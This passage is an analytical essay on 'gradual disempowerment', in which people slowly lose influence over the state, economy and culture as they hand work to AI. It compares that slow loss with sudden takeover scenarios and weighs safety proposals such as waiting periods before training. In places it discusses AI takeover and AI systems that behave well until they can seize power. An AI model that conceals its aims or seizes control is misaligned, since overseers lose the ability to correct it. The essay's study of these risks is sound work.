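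National politicians use AI in similar ways. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use it to write speeches. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI for a second opinion, and critics complained that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. The British government has built a tool called Consult to sort the public's replies to consultations into themes. In an early trial, it processed more than 2,000 replies about a Scottish proposal to regulate cosmetic procedures and identified nearly the same themes as officials did.

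Albania has gone furthest, at least in name, in giving AI a role in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement and promised that this would make government contracts free of corruption. An AI system can't resign, answer to parliament or go to prison, so the people who build and instruct it hold whatever power the title carries. That looks more like a possible power grab, or a publicity stunt, than like humans losing control of a government.

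These cases show that AI already drafts laws, advises leaders and summarises what citizens want, all of which are steps in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They are poor evidence of how common this is, because they became known for being unusual. Porto Alegre's councillors could have amended the ordinance or written their own, and nothing suggests that they have since lost that ability. Rosário's experiment is more worrying because thirty-five councillors were supposed to read the law, and none of them noticed anything that made them ask who wrote it.

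### How much new text AI writes

It is hard to tell whether AI wrote a particular paragraph, but easier to estimate how much of a large collection it wrote. AI models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 5% of sentences that AI writes. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences in a new collection, the AI share, a, must satisfy

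1.8 = 1 × (1 − a) + 5 × a

which gives a = 20%. With thousands of words instead of one, the estimate becomes fairly precise, although nobody can say which fifth of the sentences AI wrote.

Weixin Liang and colleagues used this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services, up to 24% in company press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job adverts. AI has become far better and more popular since then, so today's shares may well be higher.

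The method can underestimate the AI share if people edit out the telltale words, or overestimate it if people pick up those words from reading AI's prose and use them in their own.

The marketing company Graphite ran about 65,000 English-language articles from across the web through an AI detector and found in 2025 that AI had written roughly half of the new ones. This estimate is less reliable because it depends on one detector classifying articles individually. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. So AI may write about half of new articles but a much smaller share of what people read.

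Even a reliable figure for how much AI-written text people read wouldn't show how much influence they had lost over culture. A customer who has AI turn her angry notes into a polite complaint is still saying what she wanted to say, and her bank may take her more seriously. If she instead asks AI whether she should be angry and sends whatever it writes, the text might be identical, so word counts wouldn't distinguish the two complaints.

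### Use, dependence and loss of influence

Someone uses AI if it takes part in what they do. They depend on it if they couldn't manage without it. They have lost influence if they want a different outcome and can no longer bring it about. Each of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as stages of one process. Porto Alegre's council used AI without depending on it. Hospitals depend completely on electricity but still decide whom to treat. A bookkeeper who has never used a chatbot can lose influence over the benefit rules if the ministry stops needing anyone who understands her situation.

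Most of the available data are about AI use. The Census figures, the estimates of AI-written text and the reports of politicians consulting chatbots all show that people used AI, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

There is less data on dependence. The 1.5 million Claude conversations included 3,850 in which people seemed moderately or severely reliant on AI, some of them asking it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of these, the person seemed to have no other support, or had rejected it. For institutions, a better test would be to see what happens when the AI stops working. A ministry is dependent on AI if a week-long outage leaves it unable to pay anybody, rather than just slowing its work.

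Loss of influence is harder still to observe, because it concerns what people could have achieved if they had tried. In the economy, the closest measure is labour's share of income, since people steer the economy partly through their spending. But it measures income rather than influence, and AI is only one of several things that can change it. For the state, researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of public opinion with policy, once for the period before a government came to rely on AI and once for the period after. That would test the argument much more directly, but it would take many years.

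## Whether slow erosion would be recognised as a crisis

Researchers might need years to show that people had lost influence over their government, but voters can object to a change long before anyone has measured it. To stop gradual disempowerment, voters would have to notice it, agree that it was bad, and act together against it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their reasons mostly concern coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and AI might give governments enough influence over culture to make it harder for people to organise. Whether people notice a slow change is easier to study, because researchers can test it on other examples, such as shrinking fish stocks and a warming climate.

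### Noticing a slow change

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of researchers in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks shrank while they worked, and the next generation took the smaller stocks as its starting point. Each generation might measure a modest loss without seeing that most of the fish had gone. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

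Shifting baseline syndrome seems to be common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages saw changes in fish stocks, rainfall, pollution and other natural conditions. Of the 64 results with a clear direction, 55 suggested that older people had a higher standard for what was normal. Another 13 results were unclear. The review counted results regardless of their size or statistical significance, and about 80% came from people who observe nature through their work, such as fishers and farmers. Fisheries researchers who found no age difference may also have been less likely to publish.

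People with a shifted baseline can notice a decline and still underestimate it. In *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a study of 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, beginners who fished with lines named an average of 2 overexploited species, while the most experienced named 10.5. But about 83% of all fishers said some fish had become scarcer. A young resident of the imagined town might similarly know that the council relies on AI, but not that councillors' staff used to write the whole budget.

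People can also get used to a change within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, examined 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared each county's weekly temperature with its 1981–1990 average for the same week, then looked at how many people had posted about the weather. Unusual cold in cold places and unusual heat in hot, humid ones drew more comment, but less so where the same weather had returned year after year. Cold 3°C below the old average stopped drawing extra comment after about five years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

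Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative after five to ten years, long after they had stopped commenting on the temperatures. People had stopped finding the weather unusual without adapting to it. If the same applies to institutions, residents might be as frustrated as ever with a council that can't explain its decisions, but no longer see its failure to explain them as a change.

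Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show whether people's beliefs about climate change are affected. Those beliefs also depend on politics and on what people think scientists agree about. Climate scientists have thermometer records going back well over a century, so they can tell the public about a trend that few people would notice. Nobody has a comparable record of how much influence people have over their institutions, so recognising a decline in that influence would depend more on memory.

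If something changes at a steady speed, and people always compare the present with the same number of years ago, then

change people see = change per year × years they look back

People who compare the present only with the recent past can miss a large change that happens slowly. If summers warm by 0.05°C a year and people compare each one with the summer five years earlier, they always see a change of 0.25°C, even after 80 years, when summers have warmed by 4°C.

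Suppose a council hands over its work to AI in steps. Residents lose 2 units of influence at each step, and they object once they see a loss of 5.

| Step | Loss seen by people who compare with two steps ago | Loss seen by people who remember the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 (they object) |
| 10 | 4 | 20 |

The residents with short memories never object, however many steps the council takes, but they would object to a faster change. If one step took away 3 units instead of 2, they would see a loss of 5 over that step and the one before. AI is improving far faster than the climate is warming, which is a reason to doubt that shifting baselines would hide gradual disempowerment. But organisations adopt AI more slowly than it improves, and a council that wanted to avoid complaints could keep its steps small.

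The way evidence is presented also affects how large a gradual change seems. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for residents to skate on it, but has frozen much less often in recent decades. Researchers wondered whether the loss of skating made climate change easier to notice, and *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports the experiments that followed. In the first, more than 700 people saw a chart of a fictional town's winters, which showed either temperatures or only whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought its temperature had changed more, although their chart contained no temperatures. The effect was moderate. A typical person who saw the lake chart gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of those who saw temperatures.

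A further experiment with about 400 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think the pattern had shifted suddenly, and they agreed more about when the shift happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. They didn't test whether the illusion made anyone more willing to act.

People could track their own influence in the same way. A chart of how many hours councillors spend on the budget would probably interest nobody, but residents might notice that the council had not amended its AI system's draft for six years in a row. People could also agree in advance to treat facts like this as warnings. These warnings could mislead, because a council may leave drafts unamended either because it has lost the ability to amend them or because the drafts are good.

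### Agreeing that the change is bad

Two residents could know exactly how much work their town council had handed over to AI and still disagree about whether it was a problem. One might object that the town no longer governs itself, while the other might be satisfied because the roads are mended and the budget is balanced.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. They may support large popular movements for reform, but he thinks most of these will aim at the wrong things. He expects growing wealth to leave intellectuals room for honest disagreement. Someone could reasonably ask whether AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. If Gilens and Page are right that governments already tend to ignore most voters when elites disagree with them, those voters could fairly say they have little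 to lose.

People would normally settle an argument about whether there was a crisis by looking at results. But in Christiano's scenario, AI systems are especially good at producing results that look like prosperity, because those results are easy to measure. A rising average income would then be weaker evidence than it is today that people were getting what they wanted, so the disagreement could last even if everyone argued in good faith.

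A shifting baseline can also change what people think is fair. Grillo and Prato (2020), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model citizens who judge a leader against what they have come to expect from that leader. A leader who attacks a democratic norm lowers their expectations. If he then partly backs down, he does better than they had feared, even though he has weakened the norm. Democracy can decline in this model even when most citizens and politicians dislike the decline.

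Suppose the ministry that pays unemployment benefit announces that AI will decide every claim, including appeals. After an outcry, it lets human caseworkers keep the appeals. Claimants may feel that they have won, even though people decided all the claims a year earlier. This can happen without the ministry planning it, because governments and companies often propose more than people will accept and then compromise.

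### Creeping crises

People may accept that something is bad without treating it as urgent. Researchers who study disasters often define a crisis as a threat to a society's core values or vital systems that leaders think they must deal with now, despite great uncertainty. By this definition, a threat that nobody considers urgent isn't a crisis, however much damage it does. Other researchers define a crisis by the danger itself, so a flood is a crisis whatever people think of it.

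Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, combine the two approaches in their concept of a "creeping crisis". This is a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that develops over time and across places, shows early warning signs, receives varying attention, and never gets an adequate response from the authorities. It may have no clear beginning or end. Their examples include climate change, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

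Gradual disempowerment would fit this definition well if it happened. In several of the cases that Boin and colleagues describe, a single event made politicians treat the threat as a crisis. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, but it wasn't a political priority until Derk Wiersum, a lawyer in a case against a gang leader, was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in 2019.

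It is hard to think of an event that would make people see gradual disempowerment as a crisis. A cyberattack or a fatal error by an AI system would get attention, but people would probably treat it as a fault to repair. When a minister stops being able to write her own benefit rules, there are no deaths to draw attention to the change. Some events might still reveal how dependent people had become on AI, such as a long outage that left a ministry unable to pay anyone.

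Boin and colleagues point out that when authorities deal well with an early symptom, attention may fade while the underlying threat continues to grow. Christiano similarly argues that if people become good at stopping small failures by misbehaving AI systems, they may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to address the cause. A ministry that quickly corrects its AI system's worst decisions may therefore face less pressure to keep staff who can do the work without it.

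Boin and colleagues' examples are evidence that a long warning period doesn't guarantee an early response, even when experts have seen the danger. They don't show how often people recognise slow threats too late, because Boin and colleagues chose them to explain a concept, and their definition of a creeping crisis excludes threats that people dealt with early.

AI could make slow erosion even harder to recognise as a crisis if, as Sahoo expects, it draws governments' attention to dramatic emergencies. He thinks disempowerment would be invisible because each step would look like a sensible response to current problems. He also thinks formal ways to object could help hide it. People who know they can appeal may trust the system more, without noticing that almost no appeals succeed or that another AI system decides them.

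Sahoo's simulation represents a government's ability to challenge its AI systems as a quantity that shrinks each year:

next year's ability = this year's ability × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused)

If a government leaves half of its decisions to AI throughout and never uses its own ability, about 12% of that ability remains after 15 years. At the lowest rates of loss that Sahoo considers, about 59% remains. So the prediction that recovery becomes impossible within 15 to 20 years depends heavily on the rate of loss assumed.

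The evidence for those rates is poor. Sahoo partly bases the 9% on a 2009 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, which he says shows that people lose 10–20% of a cognitive skill each month. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* is about how people hold words in mind for a short time, not how institutions lose expertise. Sahoo's account of how emergencies crowd out slow problems is still plausible, but his simulation adds little support for it.

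### Acting together

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a catastrophe can happen gradually when the people it will harm could have resisted the early steps. In their model, a government takes every opportunity to make itself harder to vote out. Citizens care both about keeping the power to remove it and about who governs them in the meantime.

Luo and Przeworski find two ways democracy can erode. In what they call populism, citizens like the government so much that they knowingly let it weaken democracy. In what they call polarization, citizens oppose the government regardless of how attractive its challenger is, so the government can stay in office only by weakening democracy. Democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. Even then, citizens have to let a more attractive government gain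 some security in office.

A hypothetical example illustrates how populism works. Suppose citizens value the current government at 10, its rival at 6, and their power to remove a government at 3. If they keep the government, they lose that power, worth 3. If they replace it, they lose 4, the difference in value between the government and its rival. They therefore keep it, knowing what they are giving up. If they valued the rival at 8, replacing the government would lose them only 2, so they would replace it and keep their power to do so again.

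Good AI could put people in the same position. If a council's AI system is much better than any staff the council could hire, residents may see that they are losing the ability to replace it but accept this as a fair trade, so noticing the process would not stop it. The polarization result applies less well, because an AI system that does what it is told would not resist being replaced when people dislike it. But the company that sells the system has a reason to keep it in use, and might, for instance, store the council's records in a form that no other system can read.

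Those who resist may also be blamed for the trouble that follows. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses the example of a government that packs a court with its allies. If the opposition responds with boycotts or street protests, some people may see the conflict, rather than the court packing, as the problem. The opposition then loses support, and others become less willing to resist. This effect is an assumption of the model, but it is easy to imagine with AI. Caseworkers who went on strike against an automated benefits system would delay payments that the system itself would not have delayed.

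Real political oppositions have had similar trouble responding to small steps. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard draws on sixteen cases and concludes that gradual abuses of power "divide and disorient oppositions". Some opponents may want to fight the first abuse, while others want to wait for one that will anger more people.

Even people who agree completely may each wait for others to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple version of this problem in 1978. Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a protest once enough others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are protesting. But if the person who needed one other person needs two instead, the first person protests alone.

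Two crowds with almost identical views can act very differently, so it is hard to predict from opinion polls whether people would resist gradual disempowerment. A population that seems resigned to it might revolt after a small incident, while one that is deeply worried might do nothing for decades.

### Jedlička's case for conflict

Jedlička uses this unpredictability to support his objection that the slow scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out serious conflict. He raises the objection against Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues do mention a possible revolt, but Jedlička says they do so only in passing and assume that automated security forces would contain it.

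This criticism fits the paper better than it fits Duvenaud, who co-wrote it and expects large protests and a government that restricts them. But Jedlička is right that an account of how people lose control needs to explain why their attempts to resist fail.

Jedlička also argues that people may react to advanced AI before it exists. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to surpass human abilities may invest in it, ban it or fight over it, and so change what happens. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of gradual disempowerment could then prove wrong because it alarmed people into preventing it.

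Such a conflict might not return control to people. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and companies depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. Either side might win. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. Both groups recognised the threat to their livelihoods and acted together, but neither stopped mechanisation.

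Some people may also become attached to the AI systems that limit their independence. Jedlička cites research in which young children formed bonds with household robots within days and used them for comfort when their mothers were away. He also cites the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people try to recover a freedom when they feel someone is taking it away. He expects both reactions but doesn't say which would be more common. His paper gives good reasons to expect a less smooth future than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but doesn't identify the conditions under which resistance would succeed.

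### The alarm of 2026

Americans were worried about AI by late 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

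These results are evidence against the idea that people will drift into an AI future without objecting. They also fit Jedlička's view that people react to the AI they expect, since most respondents were worried about something that hadn't happened. But neither question was about people's influence over the economy, culture or the state, and someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can still be glad to have it decide benefit claims.

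News stories from the same months also mostly described sudden disasters. Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) introduced the danger as human extinction within the decade. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) began with an unstoppable disease, nuclear war, and AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

Gradual disempowerment reached a wider audience in October, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The title presents the scenario as unfamiliar, and the full headline adds that it may be the hardest to stop. The next day, Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, repeated some of the CBS interviews, so the two articles aren't independent signs of interest. Landymore quotes Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace and whose top worry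 is gradual disempowerment, as saying that many people feel powerless about it because a solution would require effort from all of society. If he is right, some people already recognise the problem and agree that it is bad, but can't see how to act together.

These four articles show that by October 2026 a reader could learn about gradual disempowerment from a major American broadcaster, so the process was far from invisible. They are too few to show how the news media as a whole covered AI.

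### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The public argument closest to the subject began on 25 November, when Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. The article reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

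Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

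Amodei's distinction works less well for the imagined council than for a car, because every step the council took was a task and nobody ever asked the AI system to govern the town. All the leaders in this dispute could keep their promises not to let AI govern society while their customers handed it one task after another.

Five days later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

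A red line is useful if there is a specific act to prohibit. A country could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human approval and then check for violations. It would be much harder to say which of the council's steps crossed a line. Human oversight could still help if the overseers understood the decisions well enough to refuse some of them.

### Whether this alarm would slow the process

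One way to judge how far the alarm of 2026 applies to gradual disempowerment is to ask what would remain of the problem if people got what they were asking for.

| What people were alarmed about | A response that would satisfy them | Likely effect on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Slow its development | Gives people more time, though they can still hand more work to existing AI |
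| AI could threaten human survival | Test AI for dangerous abilities and keep it away from weapons | Small, if the AI that replaces people is safe and obedient |
| Leaders might let superintelligent AI govern | Keep the final decision with people | Small, if people approve whatever AI recommends |
| AI might improve itself without human direction | Require human oversight of AI research | Helps if the overseers are able and willing to refuse |

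Slower development would help most, and the AP-NORC poll suggests a majority might support it. General alarm is therefore of some use even when people fear a different danger. But it could also mislead them, because if governments made a sudden takeover very unlikely, many people would conclude that the problem of control was solved. Attention would then fade in the way Boin and colleagues describe, just as AI became safe enough to use everywhere.

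Jedlička can point to 2026 as evidence for part of his argument. People became alarmed before AI had taken control of anything, and a head of government responded. But the episode wasn't a rupture. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), and American companies continued to adopt AI. Jedlička could reply that a rupture may come without warning. Granovetter's example supports that reply, but it also means no number of calm years would prove him wrong.

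### From recognition to reversal

Recognising a slow change has sometimes led people to reverse it. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the layer has begun to recover. People couldn't see or feel the damage, so they had to rely on measurements and experts to interpret them.

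The ozone layer was an unusually easy case because a small number of companies made the gases, they could develop substitutes, and most people hardly noticed the switch. Climate change is harder. Most governments have accepted for more than thirty years that it is a serious threat, but the world burns more fossil fuel than it did when they first said so, because cheap energy benefits almost everyone who uses it. AI is more like fossil fuel than like the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because its benefits go to the firm, ministry or household that uses it, while everyone shares the loss of influence.

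The record of democratic decline is also discouraging. Opposition parties and journalists usually describe the decline as it happens, but since 1994 most declines that began in democracies have not been reversed before democracy broke down.

However, alarm in 2026, even about a slightly different problem, comes while people still have leverage because they are needed. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest starts "out of the blue". In the toy example with a point of no return in year 24, an uprising in year 15 could reverse the trend, but the same uprising in year 40 would have less than a third of the leverage it needed.

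## What this means for safety efforts focused on one period

Many people who work on AI safety focus on the next few years because they expect the danger of a sudden takeover to be greatest then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants AI companies to slow down enough to get through it safely. Christiano, whose 2019 post described a slow loss of control, now expects very rapid progress very soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

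### The case for leaving the slow problem until later

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that takeover is the more urgent problem. By the time people can see a takeover or an AI-assisted coup coming, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing for it. People could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolded and respond much better than they could today, with more capable AI to help them. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose everything. Davidson concludes that this suggests putting off work on gradual disempowerment.

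Invented numbers can illustrate this argument's strength. Suppose a researcher can spend this year on either problem. Work on takeover lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points if she does it now, but not at all if she waits until the danger has passed or the takeover has happened. Work on gradual disempowerment lowers the risk by 0.1 points now, or by 0.2 points in 2030, when she will have better AI. If she starts with takeover, she can do both and lower the risk by 0.3 points, compared with only 0.1 if she starts with gradual disempowerment. Even if waiting cut the value of her work on gradual disempowerment to 0.05 points, she should still start with takeover.

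So it isn't enough to reply that gradual disempowerment gets harder to stop. To change her mind, someone would have to show that there is valuable work on it that she can do now and won't be able to do later.

Duvenaud accepts part of Davidson's case. In an online discussion of the paper he co-wrote, Duvenaud said that work on AI systems that behave well until they can seize power is still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment is a much less "shovel-ready" field. He also thought the two problems might need different skills, in which case progress on one wouldn't have to slow progress on the other.

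### What people would lose by waiting

Some of the work does have to happen now. People can track a slow change only if someone recorded how things stood at the start. Nobody in 2035 will be able to test how many of a ministry's officials could have written the benefit rules without AI in 2026.

Waiting also leaves fewer people able to respond. In the imagined town, the loss of control is easiest to see in year twenty, but by then nobody at the council can put together a different budget, because the officials who knew how are gone. The council would still lack that skill even if people had a very strong reason to act, as Davidson rightly says they would if they were about to lose everything.

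Getting through crunch time safely wouldn't solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next three years at 20% still thinks there is an 80% chance of avoiding one in that period. In that case, people would have very capable AI that does what it is told, and every firm and ministry would have good reason to use it.

Davidson's hope that better AI will help is harder to assess. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit objects that plans to leave the problem to future AI hide the hard part and hand over yet another decision. This is a fair objection to some kinds of help. If a minister asks AI to design safeguards for her ministry and then approves a design she can't follow, she has left that decision to AI too. But she could also ask it which services her staff could no longer run without AI, and check the answer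 by having them try for a week.

Duvenaud isn't sure whether AI advisers would help people act together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to make threats they can't take back, while states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power under it. He thinks the question is whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

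Putting the problem off makes sense only if someone intends to come back to it, and Duvenaud found little sign that AI companies planned to. Over two years he asked many people at the major companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like, and almost none had thought about it in detail. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, which Duvenaud thought barely covered power, the state and the role people would have.

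### Whether the process would take decades

Davidson's argument also depends on gradual disempowerment being slow, and some people expect it to be fairly quick. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought the loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

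AI that could do most people's work may arrive soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

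*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

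Such forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI learns to judge results that are hard to measure. The model that Lifland and colleagues use assumes that AI improves equally quickly at predicting which research results will hold up at a larger scale and at judging whether those results are useful in the real world. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model so that judgement of real-world usefulness improved a sixth as fast. This moved the forecast arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

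In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if models improve quickly, because organisations have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and make sure it is safe. They expect more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who expect far faster change. All five agreed that AI that matched people at everything would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

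Hassabis and Legg forecast what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how fast people will use it, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about existential risk now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. So far, firms have adopted AI much more slowly than it has improved, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But most of that AI still needed a lot of supervision, and firms might adopt AI much faster if it needed none.

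Davidson's argument depends on having enough time, which slow adoption would provide. But slow adoption might also make crunch time come later than he expects. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed, who argues that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, people will hand over much of their work to AI before it is capable of a sudden takeover, and anyone who waits for crunch time will face gradual disempowerment and the risk of a sudden takeover at once.

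### How faster progress could change the danger

In the toy example from earlier, people's leverage falls by 3% a year while the leverage they need rises by 4%, and they pass the point of no return after about 23 years. If AI made both trends three times as fast, they would pass it in less than eight years, and if it made them ten times as fast, in a little over two.

A sudden takeover might come first and make the slow process irrelevant. If the chance of a takeover is p each year, then

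chance that the slow process reaches its point of no return first = (1 − p)ᵗ

where t is the number of years until that point.

| Speed of the slow process | Years until the point of no return | Chance it comes first if takeover risk is 2% a year | Chance it comes first if takeover risk is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the toy example | 23.1 | 63% | 9% |
| Three times as fast | 7.7 | 86% | 44% |
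| Ten times as fast | 2.3 | 95% | 78% |

Faster AI progress would probably also make a takeover more likely each year. If that yearly risk and the pace of gradual disempowerment both rose in proportion to the speed of progress, gradual disempowerment would come first about as often as before. So rapid progress is not in itself a reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment, although Duvenaud has said it would be a good objection to the long period of technological unemployment the paper describes.

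Rapid progress would leave much less time to respond, however. A parliament that takes three years to pass a law could pass several in 23 years, but would be too late if it had only two years. But the gradual loss of control may not speed up as much as AI does, since a ministry still has to buy the new system, connect it to its records and decide to trust it.

### Measures that depend on a particular moment

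In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access employees have. The government could block models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

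Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much time such waits would gain.

| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
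|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The gains are small because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. Lifland also assumes that every small improvement would trigger the wait, an assumption he calls generous. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

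The benefit of a short delay depends on how long gradual disempowerment takes. A five-month delay is about 2% of a twenty-year process but about 20% of a two-year one.

The wait would directly limit the handover of work in one place, the AI companies themselves. They would need their human researchers a little longer, so the researchers would keep some influence over the companies. Evaluators inside the companies could also notice when staff started approving AI's work without reading it.

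Outside those companies, the rules would do much less. During the wait, a ministry could still use a newly released model to decide benefit claims, because the wait covers only research on more capable AI. If a council replaced two retiring clerks with a model that came out three years earlier, the proposed law would not require anyone to review that decision.

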